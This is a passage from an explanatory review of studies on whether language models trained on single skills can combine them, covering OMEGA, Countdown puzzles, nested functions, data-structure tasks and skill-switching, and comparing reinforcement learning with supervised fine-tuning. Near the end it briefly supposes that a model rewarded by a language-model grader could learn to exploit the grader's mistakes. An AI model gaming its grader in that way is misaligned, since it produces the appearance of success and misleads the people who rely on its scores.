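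Reinforcement learning on separate skills often fails to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills but left out every problem that needed both. The models often solved more than 69% of the single-skill problems, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required combining the two skills. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills that had both improved strongly in training.

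He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert the number 4 at a certain position in a list. In a whole task, it is given a series of insertions and deletions and asked only for the final list. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single-step tasks and another on whole tasks, for the same number of training steps.

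Training on whole tasks improved performance on both whole tasks and single steps, while training on single steps improved those steps but did little for whole tasks. The gap widened when the operations varied, and was widest in a task where the model had to work on several branches separately and then merge their results. In that task, nearly every version of the model handled the single steps almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps soon fell to near zero on whole tasks as the problems got longer. Two models from other families showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions.

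He and colleagues explain part of this with a bound on the chance of failure:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C \times \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single steps during practice, and C measures how well practice covers the situations in a whole task. If a task has 30 steps and practice contains the same mix of situations, C is 30, so with an error rate of 1%, the chance of failure is at most 30%. If one kind of situation is three times as common in whole tasks as in practice, C rises to 90, and the guarantee is almost worthless because it only limits the chance of failure to 90%.

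The bound doesn't cover situations that never occur in training. A model trained only on single steps has never had to choose among several skills it could use next, so even perfect single-step accuracy doesn't guarantee success when it must choose. A Skill-Mix request always requires this choice, because the model can start with any of the skills. This fits the result for Mistral, which did almost perfectly on single held-out skills after one-skill training but succeeded on only a fifth of triples.

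An experiment on tool use by He and colleagues comes closer still to simultaneous composition. A model has to turn a user's request into function calls, such as looking up the weather. Some requests need one call, and others need several independent calls, such as one for each city. A program checked the answers by exact match. Training on 300 single-call requests carried over poorly to requests with several calls, while training on 300 requests with several calls worked for both. This was a pilot study with 300 test questions, but it suggests that early mistakes spoiling later steps do not fully explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

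Transfer was weak when the new task required a skill that training had never covered. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained to build a search tree from single numbers was asked to build one from points with two coordinates, which requires splitting the points along one dimension at a time. The gain was small, and training directly on the new task helped far more. Performance on tasks set in everyday language, such as booking clinic appointments, also improved only modestly. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because Zhao and colleagues had trained their models on every held-out skill on its own.

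Supervised fine-tuning results from Wei and colleagues also favour training on combined skills, but the study's design is weaker. They cite Skill-Mix as a motivation but tested their models on WildBench instead, a set of difficult requests from real users, where scores can be negative. Adding 500 two-skill instructions to the one-skill instructions raised a model's score from −22.75 to 23.91, and a mixture of all combination sizes reached 31.52.

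Learning to combine skills probably doesn't fully explain a gain of more than 46 points from 500 examples. The model had only been pre-trained, and a language model wrote the new two-skill examples, so the examples may also have taught the model being trained what a good answer looks like. Wei and colleagues also didn't check which skill combinations the WildBench requests contain, so the scores can't be split into new and familiar combinations.

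### Larger puzzles and new shapes

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), whose team includes two of the Skill-Mix researchers, studies reinforcement learning on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target with the four basic operations, using each number once. For example, it can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The paper treats each operation as a skill and each solution as a combination of skills with a particular shape. The shape is the solution with its numbers replaced by letters, so 9/3 + 1 has the shape A/B + C.

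This separates two abilities that most studies mix together. One is solving larger puzzles than those in training, which resembles going from three skills to five in Skill-Mix. The other is solving puzzles of a familiar size but a new shape, which resembles combining a new set of three skills.

They trained three Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. To stop easy additions from dominating, they generated roughly equal numbers of puzzles for most of the 114 possible shapes. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing dataset, 18 of the 114 shapes did not appear. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

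| Numbers in the puzzle | Solved at least once in 32 attempts, before → after | Average success per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | .42 → 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (in training) | .00 → .93 | .82 |
| 5 (new) | .02 → .68 | .36 |
| 6 (new) | .01 → .41 | .10 |

The skills carried over to larger puzzles, but the model quickly became less reliable as the puzzles grew. With six numbers, it solved 41% of puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 10% of the time. Skill-Mix counts the best of three attempts, so its scores also make models look somewhat more reliable than they are.

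Park and colleagues tested new shapes by removing A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number shape that extends it, such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these shapes during training, first the three-number one and then the longer ones. The original model could already write expressions of these shapes but rarely did for the puzzles that needed them, so training seems to have taught it when to use them.

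Of the studies with checkable answers, this one is the closest to Zhao and colleagues' test of new combinations, and its results agree with theirs. However, the model here had practised both division and addition in many other combinations, whereas Zhao and colleagues' model had never seen the held-out skills in any combination it was trained on.

The shape of a solution also mattered more than its size. Among four-number solutions with a division as the last step, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when the two sides were balanced, as in (A + B)/(C + D). Its accuracy was 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last, as in A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out what follows. Larger models had less trouble with this, but even the 7-billion-parameter model did best on balanced solutions.

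Park and colleagues found a similar preference in a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Proofs with the harder part at the end made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of its output after reinforcement learning. They had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they used the training data for comparison instead.

Skill-Mix has no comparable analysis. Two sets of four skills can differ in difficulty as much as two expressions with four numbers, depending on how the skills fit together, but a full-mark rate averages over all sets.

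### Does a model need a head start?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model the new skill of combining old ones. In their task, the model predicts the result of applying functions to a string of characters. For two such functions f and g, f(g(x)) means applying g first and then f to the result. The paper's released datasets include training problems at levels 1 and 2 and test problems at level 8, where the level appears to be the number of nested functions.

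*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its problems link several calculations in a finite field (a number system with a finite number of elements), each using the result of the one before. The researchers fine-tuned a model with supervised learning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on these longer problems if the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

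The two papers may disagree less than it seems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that actually happen. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts at it. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.999^8 \approx 0.992$$

and when every attempt gets the same score, GRPO has nothing to prefer. A model that has never combined two calculations may almost never solve a problem with three to five. Training on two nested functions, as in Yuan and colleagues' data, starts from an easier point, where the model probably succeeds now and then.

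The Countdown results fit this explanation. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved almost no puzzles with four numbers, even in 32 attempts, but it solved 42% of those with three. It had some successes on the smaller puzzles to build on, and it later learned the larger ones. This is my reading of three separate experiments, though.

### Switching from one skill to the next

In longer tasks, models often fail at the point where one skill has to give way to another. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* introduces a measure of this difficulty, called skill entropy. For a switch from skill a to skill b, it is

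$$\text{SkE}(a,b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{acc}_a + \text{acc}_b) + 0.1}{\text{acc}_{ab} + 0.1}$$

The first two accuracies are for problems that need only one of the skills, and the third is the average accuracy per step when b follows a in a single task. If a model gets 80% and 60% right separately but only 50% when the skills are linked, the result is 0.8/0.6, about 1.33. A value near 1 means that linking the skills adds little difficulty. The researchers measured all the values with one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the hardest switch was from planning to extracting information.

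The most common failure was to continue using the previous skill. For example, after a geometry calculation, a model gave a short number in answer to a question that asked for creative writing. The strongest models were roughly half as accurate on steps where they picked the wrong skill as on steps where they picked the right one. Some of that difference may be because harder steps cause both wrong choices of skill and wrong answers.

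The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks that link skills from six domains, including mathematics, coding and logic. They used 3,000 tasks for supervised fine-tuning, then another 6,000 for reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The other also had the model name the skill behind each step, and rewarded it if its sequence of skills was about as difficult, measured by skill entropy, as the intended one. Three further domains appeared only in the test.

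| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answers only | Reinforcement learning, answers and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34.4 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| Instruction following (new) | 64.2 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Context retrieval (new) | 59.2 | 55.4 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Creative writing (new) | 68.8 | 60.2 | 68.8 | 85.6 |

Practice on linked skills clearly helped, but the advantage of the extra reward is less certain. It is 9.6 points in the overall scores but only 4.6 in a plain average of the nine domains (63.7 against 59.1). Different weights for the domains may explain the difference. The largest gain among the new domains was in creative writing, which a language model graded. The reward is also quite loose, because a wrong sequence of skills earns full credit if its average difficulty matches that of the right one.

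### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

In the table above, supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores in two of the three new domains, while both versions of reinforcement learning matched or beat the original model in all three. This favours reinforcement learning, but the comparison is uneven because the reinforcement-learning versions were trained on 6,000 more tasks and appear to have started from the fine-tuned model.

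He and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly on their data-structure tasks. For supervised fine-tuning, a program filled in templates to produce worked solutions that updated the data structure step by step. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the length it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Accuracy fell less with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a model trained only on correct solutions gets no practice at noticing and fixing its own mistakes, which matter more as a sequence grows. The templates' fixed wording may also have hurt the fine-tuned model.

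*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a theoretical explanation for the same difference. It argues that supervised fine-tuning often ties a model to the kinds of solutions it has seen, while reinforcement learning helps it isolate reusable steps and recombine them.

Other results make it hard to say which training method is better in general. Zhao and colleagues' models improved on unseen combinations with supervised fine-tuning alone. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning did not work on longer problems until the model had seen some shorter combinations in supervised fine-tuning. When Park and colleagues used supervised training on Countdown, the model did not have the special difficulty with expressions whose complicated part comes last. A model that copies finished solutions can learn to write such expressions without having to discover them first.

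None of these experiments applied reinforcement learning to Skill-Mix. The advantage of reinforcement learning on long sequences might not matter much for a text of two or three sentences. The reward would also have to come from a grader rather than a program, so a model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies differ in what they held out and in how much combined practice they allowed, which explains many of their differences.

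| Study | Combinations in training | New in the test | Who or what checked | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* | None in the main test | All combinations | GPT-4o-mini for texts, a program for strings | Modest on texts, very uneven on strings |
| *Skill Neologisms* | Each new skill with other partners | One pair of skills | GPT-5 for texts, exact answers for digits | Good |
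| *OMEGA* | None | Problems that need both skills | Known answers | Mostly absent |
| He and colleagues | None, or whole tasks | Longer tasks | A program | Poor after single steps, better after whole tasks |
| Park and colleagues | Three or four numbers | Larger puzzles and new shapes | Arithmetic | Good, but less reliable as size grows |
| Yuan and colleagues | Up to two nested functions | Deeper nesting | Known answers | Present |
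| *Select and Improve* | Two-part problems in fine-tuning, or none | Longer problems | Known answers | Present only with two-part problems |
| *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* | Two to ten linked steps | Three domains | Programs and Claude Opus 4.7 | Present, but uneven |

The best-supported finding is that training on combined skills helps with other combinations. This holds for texts, digits, arithmetic and function calls, and for both training methods. Most of the evidence does not depend on a language model as grader. The studies that tested combinations of several sizes also found that success declines as combinations grow, as it does in Skill-Mix.

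The results conflict most on whether practicing single skills is enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* and in He and colleagues' experiments, it rarely was, but the models trained with random letters sometimes combined their skills almost perfectly. The evaluator told those models how many skills to use and when to start the next one, while the models in the other two studies had to work this out themselves. The string results therefore show that a model can carry out a second skill after a first, but not whether it would know to do so without being told.

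Zhao and colleagues' held-out test falls between these cases. They trained models to combine some skills, then tested them on combining others that the models had practised only one at a time. None of the studies in the table repeats that design in full. The digit experiment comes close, since its model had practised combining familiar operations before it learned a new one separately. The success rates of .36 and .46 suggest that the ability to combine partly carries over, but each of those test pairs included a familiar operation. The researchers also tested the two new operations together after teaching them separately, and the invented tokens worked clearly better than examples in the request, but by then the model had already practised each new operation with familiar partners. A stricter test would teach each new operation only on its own before combining the two.
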